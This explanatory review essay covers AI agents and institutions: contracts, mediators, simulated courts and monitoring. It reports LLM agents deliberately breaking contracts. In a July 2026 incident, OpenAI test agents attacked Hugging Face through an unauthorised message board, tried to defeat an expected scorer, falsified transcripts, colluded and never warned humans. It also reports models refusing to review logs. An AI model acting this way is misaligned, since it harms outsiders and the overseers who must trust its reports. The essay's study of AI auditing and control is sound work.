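*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when nothing enforces a contract. In the main scenario, a customer and a caterer negotiate prices, deliveries and payments in ordinary language, then carry out the contract over 11 simulated weeks. Each can see what the other paid or delivered, so monitoring is easy, but no one punishes a breach.

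To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts with a programmed partner that complied until the model broke the contract. The models did so in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods, and earned about 6% more than a customer that complied.

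The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

The breach rate fell considerably, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the prompts prohibited the models from breaking the contract first or described incentives such as repeated dealings. The written ban in the two-firm market had no such effect, perhaps because breaking a signed contract is easier to recognise than colluding. The models earned less when they complied, so an owner who wants the extra profit has a reason to leave the instruction out.

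LLMs may prefer enforceable contracts. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs that hired others mostly chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often relied on bonuses based on trust.

### Contracts in code and in words

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared unenforced promises with two kinds of binding contract. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of coloured squares, and each move used up a chip of the matching colour. One player had almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help.

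Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Across six models, they failed to honour 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

With a coded contract, a judge model turned the players' agreement into a list of squares and payments that both players had to accept. The program then made each payment automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero for the game. With a natural-language contract, the judge reread the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

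On boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. The natural-language contract led to worse results than no contract, even though the judge was highly accurate.

The problem was how the agents responded to the contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed help with four. Players with coded contracts proposed another 3.0 deals per game to cover the rest. Those with natural-language contracts proposed only 1.4, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade further, even though it didn't cover all the squares they needed help with.

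Most models played each board only once per condition, so small differences could be due to chance. The results still suggest that a contract should make clear what it leaves out, as the coded version did with an explicit list of squares.

### Mediators that help parties settle

"Mediator" more often means someone who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement. This kind of mediator suggests terms but does not act for the parties and cannot impose a decision as a judge can. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a related role with people who had negotiated the sale of a web domain. An LLM interviewed each party in confidence and proposed an improved deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it. Participants with this help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale.

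Two experiments from 2025 used an LLM as a mediator between other LLMs that played the disputants. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) based its simulations on 330 real civil disputes from China. The mediator heard both sides, proposed a solution and led at most five rounds of bargaining. A case counted as a success only if every party accepted the final proposal.

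By default, 82% of cases succeeded. The rate fell to 29% when one party was told to compete (put its own interests first) and to 11% when all parties were. It was 99% when all parties were told to compromise. Every case had a mediator, so these results show how much success depends on the parties but not how much the mediator contributed.

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) included runs without a mediator. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. A "generic" mediator used simple prompts to decide when to speak and what to say. A "social" mediator looked for specific problems, such as misunderstandings or anger, and chose a strategy to address them. The table shows the average rise in agreement from the start to the end of a conversation, in percentage points.

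| How the parties negotiate | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator helped competing and accommodating parties but made no difference to those without an assigned style. Parties that avoided difficult topics did better without any mediator. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations. GPT-4.1 was both the mediator and the judge of how far the parties agreed, so the scores could be biased towards its own interventions.

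Neither simulation tested whether the parties would keep their agreements. Reaching an agreement may be easier for LLM agents than keeping it, since agents in the study by Sajja and colleagues agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations.

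## Simulated courts: language models as judges of other agents

Unlike these mediators, judges can impose their decisions. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a simulated legal system in which language models judge disputes, punish offenders and write new laws.

In the main scenario, one company employs three workers in an isolated town. The company tries to maximise its capital, while the workers try to maximise their welfare, an index of cash, pay, working hours and workplace safety. Both sides may break the law if they think it will benefit them. Each agent acts twice a month for four months, and the model DeepSeek-Chat plays every role, including the judge.

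### From lawsuit to new law

To sue the company, a worker states the claim and the reason as its action for that round. The company can sue workers in the same way. Four modules, all of them language models, then share the work:

1. The Game Master works out what each action led to.
2. The judge decides whether the defendant broke an existing law.
3. The enforcement module sets the penalty.
4. At fixed intervals, the legislature reviews past suits, especially those that no law covered, and adds, changes or repeals laws.

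The judge's instructions forbid the use of outside legal knowledge, ethics or common sense, and require acquittal if no article explicitly covers the act. They also explain how to calculate penalties, so the second and third modules may overlap more than this division suggests.

Some runs began without laws. The workers' first suits failed, the company carried on as before, and the workers began to protest and strike. In the second month the legislature started to close the gaps in the law, and workers could win in court. The company then looked for ways to exploit them that the new laws did not cover.

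Other runs began with a few basic laws, one of which set a minimum wage of $30 an hour. A company that pays less must make up the shortfall and pay a penalty of "200% of the total wages owed". Suppose it pays one worker $29.50 an hour for 80 hours, a shortfall of $40. The penalty is $80 if "wages owed" means the shortfall, but $4,800 if it means the full $2,400 due for those hours. The judge has to choose a reading, and another judge could choose differently.

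On the first reading, a conviction costs the company $120 in total. By the deterrence condition, underpaying is not profitable if at least one in three violations leads to a conviction.

### Corruption, bias and court fees

Wang and colleagues ran each setting six times. The table gives averages per run.

| Setting | Suits by workers | Suits by the company | Protests and sabotage | Workers' welfare |
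|---|---|---|---|---|
| No legal system | – | 0 | 8.0 | 58.8 |
| Laws develop from nothing | 7.0 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 67.5 |
| The same, with corruption | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 | no figure given |
| Basic laws from the start | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| The same, with court fees | 5.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 69.6 |

In the corrupt setting, rulings and laws that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being changed to favour the company. In the wage example, even a worker who always sued before an otherwise perfect judge would have only a 30% chance of winning. Underpaying would then cost the company an average of $36 and save it $40.

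Corruption most clearly affected who used the courts. Workers sued about half as often, and the company sued five times as often. Wang and colleagues also describe workers turning to protest and sabotage as exploitation worsened, but the average number of such acts was the same as without corruption.

The results also conflict with the paper's explanation for the effect of court fees, which is that workers were discouraged from suing because it cost them $200 and counted as an absence from work. Workers sued slightly more often with the fee than without it, while protests almost disappeared. The five-point drop in welfare could be chance, since welfare varied by more than that within each setting.

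In further runs, the courts and the legislature favoured either the workers or the company. Workers sued 12.8 times per run when the bias was in their favour and 3.0 times when it favoured the company. The company sued 0.2 times per run when the bias favoured the workers and 6.8 times when it was in the company's favour.

Workers' trust in the courts affected how often they sued, even when the law was neutral. Workers with a positive view of the legal system sued 9.2 times per run. Workers whose prompts described the courts as slow and unable to protect the weak never sued, and protested more. The prompt nearly dictates that result, but the result points to a weakness of any court that acts only on complaints. If agents expect to lose, they will not bring cases, so the judge's accuracy won't matter.

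These figures describe what the parties did and how well off the workers were. They don't show whether the judge's verdicts were correct.

Wang and colleagues separately tested deterrence by having models role-play 10,000 people, each tempted to commit a crime such as stealing a handbag. For one country, the share who chose the crime rose sharply when the prompt ruled out legal consequences and fell to zero when it described a prison sentence of a year or more. This suggests that models respond to a penalty they know about. The prompts did not vary the chance of being caught separately from the size of the penalty, so the experiment can't test the deterrence condition itself.

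### Four reasons to break a speed limit

The judge in *Law in Silico* decides only whether an act broke a law. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that an institution also needs to know why the agent broke it. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation. A driverless taxi that exceeds a 50 km/h limit could be committing any of the four, and a speed camera would record the same thing in each case.

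| Type | Why the taxi speeds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | To arrive sooner on an empty road, in the hope that nobody notices | A fine, and a check on whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | The passenger has a medical emergency | The breach goes on record, but the institution waives the fine |
| Civil disobedience | The taxi's owner announces the breach, argues that the limit is wrong and accepts the fine | A fine, and a record of the protest for those who review the rules |
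| Trolling | The owner wants to show that rich people can ignore the law | A fine, with no influence on the rule, though the size of fines may need review |

The third row adapts the paper's example, in which activists openly post images that a social media platform prohibits. They accept their bans and campaign to change the rule.

The proposed system handles a case in three steps. It first establishes which norms applied, whether the agent broke one, and whether a valid justification cancels the sanction. If no justification does, it classifies the breach by the agent's stated reason, openness and willingness to accept a sanction. It then assigns the response for that category. Honest mistakes form a separate category with a milder response. A breach that fits no other category counts as a direct violation, so an agent that wants leniency has to give an argument that the institution accepts.

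The judge in *Law in Silico* would have to convict the taxi with the sick passenger unless the speed law itself mentioned emergencies. To find bad laws, Wang and colleagues' legislature relies mainly on suits that no law covers, while Slavkovik and colleagues' design also uses cases where agents break an existing law in protest.

Their design is conceptual, and they did not test it on agents. Its weak point is how it decides which arguments to accept. At a minimum, an argument must be relevant, fit the agent's account and not conflict with reliable evidence. A taxi that invents a passenger's chest pain could pass all three tests if nobody recorded the passenger's condition. The system also recognises trolls partly by their failure to give a reason. A troll that writes a manifesto could therefore pass as a protester, and its violations would then count as evidence against the law.

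### Separating the rule-maker, the executor and the judge

An agent that writes a marketplace's refund policy, holds the buyers' money and decides their complaints could interpret every unclear case in its own favour, and nobody else would have the authority to object. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, calls such an arrangement, in which the same agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions, a "Logic Monopoly". Ruan proposes dividing these powers among three independent branches.

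Ruan supports the case with a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. That result is a reason to want an outside check on agents, but it doesn't show that three branches work better than, say, one good auditor. The proposal relies on a blockchain and a token from Ruan's own organisation, the NetX Foundation. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border payment.

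*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) assigns the legislative, executive and judicial roles to different kinds of actor. Agents vote on rules, which become programs on a public blockchain. Software carries out the work within those rules, and a human panel judges violations. Penalties fall on the agent's owner, who has money and legal standing.

Their plan also calls for panels of at least five judges, and preferably seven, with no links to the participating agents. Each judge puts down a deposit and can lose it by a two-thirds vote. If a mission is worth V and seven judges each deposit V/7, bribing the necessary five costs at least 5V/7, or 71% of V. Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be irrational, but by this calculation alone, a briber who stood to gain all of V could still make a profit of up to 29% of V.

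In the April 2026 version of the paper, the main experiments were still running, and only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts were complete. The planned experiments replace the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, so they can test the arrangement around the judges but not how well people would judge.

Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built and tested more of their system, *Agoran*, in which agents negotiate how to divide a mobile network among customers such as a video service and a factory. A legislative agent looks up the regulations, an executive agent reports on the state of the network, and a judicial agent screens messages for abuse and manipulation. The judicial agent can warn the sender or temporarily reduce its influence in the negotiation. It can also give credits to constructive agents.

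The legislative agent answered all 50 test questions about radio regulations correctly, while the same model without access to the documents got 8% right. When the harmless messages came from neutral agents, the judicial agent caught 249 of 270 toxic messages and wrongly flagged 1 of 180 harmless ones. When they came from merely disagreeable agents, it caught 230 toxic messages and wrongly flagged 12 harmless ones, so an agent that bargains hard is more likely to get an undeserved warning.

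In an experiment by Chatzistefanidis and colleagues, warnings moved toxic agents' proposals about 20% closer to the group's emerging agreement. The experiment tested only warnings, not fines or credits. Moving closer to the group is an imperfect measure of good behaviour, because a warned agent might give up a fair objection.

The separation of powers in Agoran is mostly a division of tasks. Each negotiating agent contains its own legislative, executive and judicial components, so the branches are not independent institutions in the way a court is independent of the parties before it.

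### Rulings that everyone can see

A court's verdict may matter even if the court cannot enforce it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast developed a theory of how this works among self-interested people. Much of the punishment in a society comes from ordinary members who criticise, avoid or refuse to deal with an offender. They lose something by doing so, and the punishment has little effect unless others punish the same acts. They therefore need a shared source of judgments about which acts are punishable.

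In the camera market, one buyer who boycotts a dishonest seller loses a possible purchase and hardly hurts the seller. If a court publishes its ruling and most buyers act on it, the seller loses its business. For this to work, rulings must be public, clear, stable and neutral enough for buyers to predict what the court will decide and what other buyers will do.

In a small group, members can learn the rules by watching what others punish. As a group grows and becomes more varied, its members disagree more often about what is acceptable, and an identifiable institution has to settle the question. The institution can also change a rule without destroying everyone's expectations, as a legislature does when it makes seat belts compulsory.

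Hadfield and co-authors apply this argument to AI agents. They doubt that developers can write all of a society's norms into a model in advance, because norms change and depend on context. In their view, agents need "normative competence", the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. Agents also need institutions that work as fast as they do and issue rulings they can read.

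This argument is theoretical, but it describes a function that the simulated courts mostly lack, since their judges settle individual cases and affect agents outside the dispute only incidentally. It also implies that a judge's errors are more serious, because if every agent follows an authoritative ruling, a mistaken one leads the whole market to punish an innocent seller.

### Inconsistent, partial or persuadable judges

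A judge model may decide identical cases differently, for example by interpreting "wages owed" in two ways. A platform can reduce this risk by defining terms precisely and having an ordinary program do the arithmetic. It can also submit the same case several times, changing the parties' names and the order of their statements, and send the case to a human if the verdicts differ.

Bias towards similar models is harder to detect. A judge may accept mistakes that it would make itself, as in Kim and colleagues' grading test. Hiding the parties' names would not prevent this, because the judge would accept the same mistake from any party. *Law in Silico* could not reveal such a bias, since all the parties ran on the same model as the judge.

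A stronger model may also win by arguing better. The Game Master in *Law in Silico* established what each action had caused, but in a real dispute much of the evidence may come from the parties. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, judges did worse than chance against much larger deceptive models. The judge that read natural-language contracts in Wyse and colleagues' trading game was highly accurate, but it had a narrow question to answer and access to the full negotiation.

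Persuasive wording can still affect the outcome when a formula replaces the judge. Agoran also has a rule-based trust score, which deducts points for contradictions but adds some for words such as "because" and "therefore". An agent that contradicts itself can recover some of the lost points by using those words. The effect is limited because most of the score depends on whether the agent's numerical claims are true.

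### What an appeal can fix

Slavkovik and colleagues assume that the institution never makes mistakes, and they leave the right to contest its decisions to future work. Appeals would help only under certain conditions. Suppose a first judge and an appeal judge each convict 90% of guilty agents and 10% of innocent ones, and everyone who may appeal does. The third row uses the correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family.

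| Right of appeal | Guilty agents punished | Innocent agents punished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| For the convicted agent, independent errors | 81% | 1% |
| For the convicted agent, same model family | 84% | 4% |
| For whichever side loses | 90% | 10% |

In this example, letting only convicted agents appeal cuts wrongful punishment by 90% if the judges err independently. It does not weaken deterrence, because the gap between the punishment rates for guilty and innocent agents stays at 80 percentage points. The benefit shrinks when the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if the second judge always repeats the first judge's verdict.

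If accusers can appeal too, the second judge decides every case, and the error rates are the same as with one judge. An appeal improves the outcome for both sides only if it goes to a more accurate judge or to one with evidence that the first judge lacked.

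## The Hugging Face incident: reading the logs afterwards

The simulated courts hear a case only when somebody brings one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and investigators found no sign that any agent had tried to warn a human. The investigators reconstructed most of the agents' actions from logs after the attack.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to test how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the attacking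 agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents had exercises with no valid solution, so they looked for ways to cheat. They expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject dishonest answers, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running such a check. The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but these agents tried to defeat the check they expected.

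### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The table draws on the technical report that OpenAI published in August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board |
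| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the run could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted detection picked up the attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
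| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's monitoring therefore produced warnings before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on 27 June the responders knew agents were using a message board. The failure that day was in adjudication, because staff saw the activity and judged that they did not need to stop the run.

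In early July, OpenAI responded mainly by closing the routes that the agents had used, and it restarted the tests. By the next day, agents had found another way to communicate. They still had unsolvable exercises and a reason to look for new opportunities.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's agents were carrying it out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. It linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

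OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It maintains that its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate this.

OpenAI has since promised to monitor its models' reasoning more closely and to alert staff faster, within 30 minutes of a problem, according to CyberScoop. Hugging Face says a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which matters because the attack began on a Saturday. Faster alerts alone would not have helped on 27 June, because staff received the alert and let the run continue.

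### No agent warned a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, so the warnings went to the agents causing the problem.

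Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, so ignorance does not explain their silence. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Most of the agents ran on one model and all of them used the same board, so the roughly 1,300 transcripts don't represent independent decisions to keep quiet. Still, some agents in Ozer and colleagues' coding teams did disclose a teammate's cheating, which took only a sentence in a final report they were already writing. Ye and Steinhardt's agents had a reporting channel and instructions to use it. OpenAI could repeat a safe version of the exercise with and without a similar channel to test whether it would have made a difference.

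### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents enforced rules on one another, but these rules served the agents' own project. They marked messages HOLD to ask others to pause, and VETO or STOP to prevent or end an action. An agent could also be the "owner" of a shared resource, with the right to decide who changed it. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents posted about 3,800 messages of this general kind, including plans and assignments.

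In one team, only the owner was supposed to change a certain shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and replaced the file only after nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work this well. Another agent waited about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead, and some agents ignored holds altogether.

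Agents also pressed one another to keep promises. One had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to postpone the experiment. Another agent urged it to keep its word because the result could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

One veto did protect an outsider. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent, which was itself central to the attack on Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea.

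This enforcement was weak, since nobody imposed fines or bans and compliance depended on persuasion. Yet it helped hundreds of agents work together, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding on other agents' work. That much cooperation would count as a success in a public goods game, but here it harmed outsiders.

The board's rules could also replace the rules humans had set. One agent found credentials for an outside service and reasoned that it was free to explore what they gave access to because the board had issued no hold. A platform that relies on peer enforcement therefore has to check which rules the peers are enforcing.

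### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August, and had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The transcripts included the agents' private reasoning, which a monitor that reads only messages would miss.

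Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Even if every transcript were only one million tokens long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The model first searched every transcript for one type of behaviour at a time, such as deceiving humans, and rated each find from 1 to 5. Other AI reviewers then read the highest-rated finds and a random selection of the rest, looked up the context and wrote summaries. The investigators ran 12 such searches on the full set of transcripts and read selected passages themselves. All this used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits for OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free.

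The reviewers produced well over a thousand pages, and Wijk and colleagues call them "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second reviewer suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the act.

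That leniency is especially worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. It might excuse conduct that it would engage in itself, just as the graders in Kim and colleagues' test accepted their own kinds of error. The investigators saw no evidence that the model had lied to them, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to confirm that it hadn't (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

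### Checking the reviewers

The investigators' best check was whether any transcripts were missing. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned Hugging Face, and asked an AI reviewer to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It found the transcripts for only three of the 15. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger sample suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

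For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the reviewer found the exact action behind 93 and linked six more to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The wider search also revealed that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small tests.

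The investigators also had to work out the order of events, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. A program estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. To test the program, the investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with its estimates. Over about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the program's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

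Questions of interpretation were harder to check. The search for agents that thought of warning a human returned ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples. Reading the results can expose false positives, but not the examples a search missed. The reviewers also reported that 97 of 100 agents had joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, but the investigators had no time to inspect those classifications closely. Their findings about which agents took part and when are therefore better supported than their findings about why they did.

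### How reliably AI audits AI

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested model auditors on human-labelled transcripts from an earlier METR dataset of agents working on benchmark tasks. They used the two models METR had originally tested, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (an agent cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Catching more meant raising more false alarms. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do it.

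They conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for finding almost every case. A short calculation shows why. If a share x of transcripts contains misbehaviour, an auditor with true positive rate t and false positive rate f flags a share F = tx + f(1 − x). Solving for x gives

**x = (F − f) / (t − f)**

Suppose t is 0.8, f is 0.05 and the auditor flags 12.5% of transcripts. Then x is 0.075/0.75, or 10%. This estimate is correct even though 36% of the flags are wrong and the auditor misses a fifth of the real cases. An investigator can therefore learn how widespread a problem is without knowing exactly which agents were involved, but a platform needs that information to ban them.

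The estimate depends on knowing t and f, which may differ between sets of logs. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their work. An auditor that recognises these may do worse on logs from hundreds of agents that cooperate without such instructions and write to one another in dense shorthand. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, as GPT-5.6 Sol had to do at OpenAI.

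### Who set the questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident or how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Critics argued that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent, particularly since OpenAI decides whether to invite the investigators again.

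Wijk and colleagues reply that they took no payment apart from the free credits. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they asked. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

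The random samples support their account of what the agents did. They also make it unlikely that OpenAI withheld many of the relevant transcripts, provided that the record of the board, which OpenAI also supplied, was nearly complete. But the samples don't show why staff let the run continue on 27 June. That question was outside the agreed scope, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of its own decision. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

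A stronger arrangement would limit redactions to specific grounds, such as security, and let investigators choose the questions and the period. Companies might then be less willing to admit investigators voluntarily, which is the problem Wijk and colleagues had in mind. Making such investigations compulsory after serious incidents would remove the option to refuse.

### Seven months in the logs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

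That scan did not include a set of transcripts that Anthropic already had. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff had seen warning signs and misjudged them.

Searching everything, however, can produce too many false alarms. Anthropic's review eventually covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. An auditor with the 5% false positive rate from Hall and Thompson's test would raise about 24 million false alarms on that many benign transcripts. To keep the number below 500, it could wrongly flag only about one in a million. Companies therefore need to narrow the search before a model or a person reads closely,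 but an error in this step hid the January incident. One way to catch such an error is to trace a random sample of known events back to the selected transcripts, as the METR team did with messages.

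## Agents from different organisations: what is logged, shared or hidden

One company held most of the records of the attack on Hugging Face, but when two companies' agents trade with each other, each company has records of only its own side. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), funded by Australia's industry department, provides a framework for such cases. It distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. A company's ability to find out what went wrong decreases from the first situation to the third.

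### A server purchase

In one example, a company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware on a marketplace where each supplier has its own sales agent. The company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its permission only once, at the start, and agrees to a price above the new limit.

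Suppose the price is $16,000, and the marketplace lets buyers cancel if their agent exceeded a limit that was already in force. The buyer says it lowered the limit on Tuesday, the day before the deal. The seller suspects the buyer found a cheaper offer on Thursday and altered its records to get out of the deal.

| Information | Buyer | Seller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's spending limit and any changes to it | Yes | No | No |
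| The seller's costs and lowest acceptable price | No | Yes | No |
| Messages sent through the marketplace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Messages that the two agents exchange elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No |
| An agent's instructions and reasoning | Its own agent's | Its own agent's | No |
| Quotes and deals between other firms | No | No | Those on its own systems |

Neither firm can link the change of limit to the deal with evidence that the other must accept. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. The firms also can't see the wider market, so the buyer can't tell whether several suppliers' agents are coordinating their quotes.

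Purchases with agents on both sides still seem rare. Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few of them deliberately connect agents to one another. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human.

### What shared infrastructure would add

An identity registry would link each agent to a company responsible for it. A seller could then confirm that a procurement agent acts for the buyer it claims to represent. If the buyer runs ten copies of the agent, each copy needs its own identity, or the records won't show which one made the deal.

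The registry could also issue a credential showing that an agent may spend a certain amount. If the buyer lowered the limit, it would have to revoke the old credential, and the seller would have to learn of the revocation in time. Decentralised systems usually handle this by making credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents.

Payment companies have built part of such a system. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Agents on the open internet, however, have no equivalent of Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites.

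A shared log would let an investigator combine the two firms' records. Each firm would cryptographically sign the entries about its own agents. The signature shows which firm vouches for an entry but, as Reid and colleagues point out, does not prove that the recorded action happened.

A common platform could prevent the dispute. It could require both agents to confirm the terms in a standard format, then give each company a day to cancel, during which the manager would probably have noticed the $16,000. The platform could also define words such as "delivery", which one agent may take to mean that the goods have left the warehouse and the other that they have arrived. Without a definition, even a complete log of their messages wouldn't show which agent was right.

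The simplest remedy needs no shared infrastructure. The buyer's system could check the agent's permission again just before it agrees to a deal.

### Deterrence when part of the activity is hidden

The deterrence condition so far used a single detection chance for every breach. Suppose the platform can't see a share h of what agents do, and breaches are as common in the hidden part as elsewhere. The condition becomes

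**p(1 − h)S ≥ Δπ**

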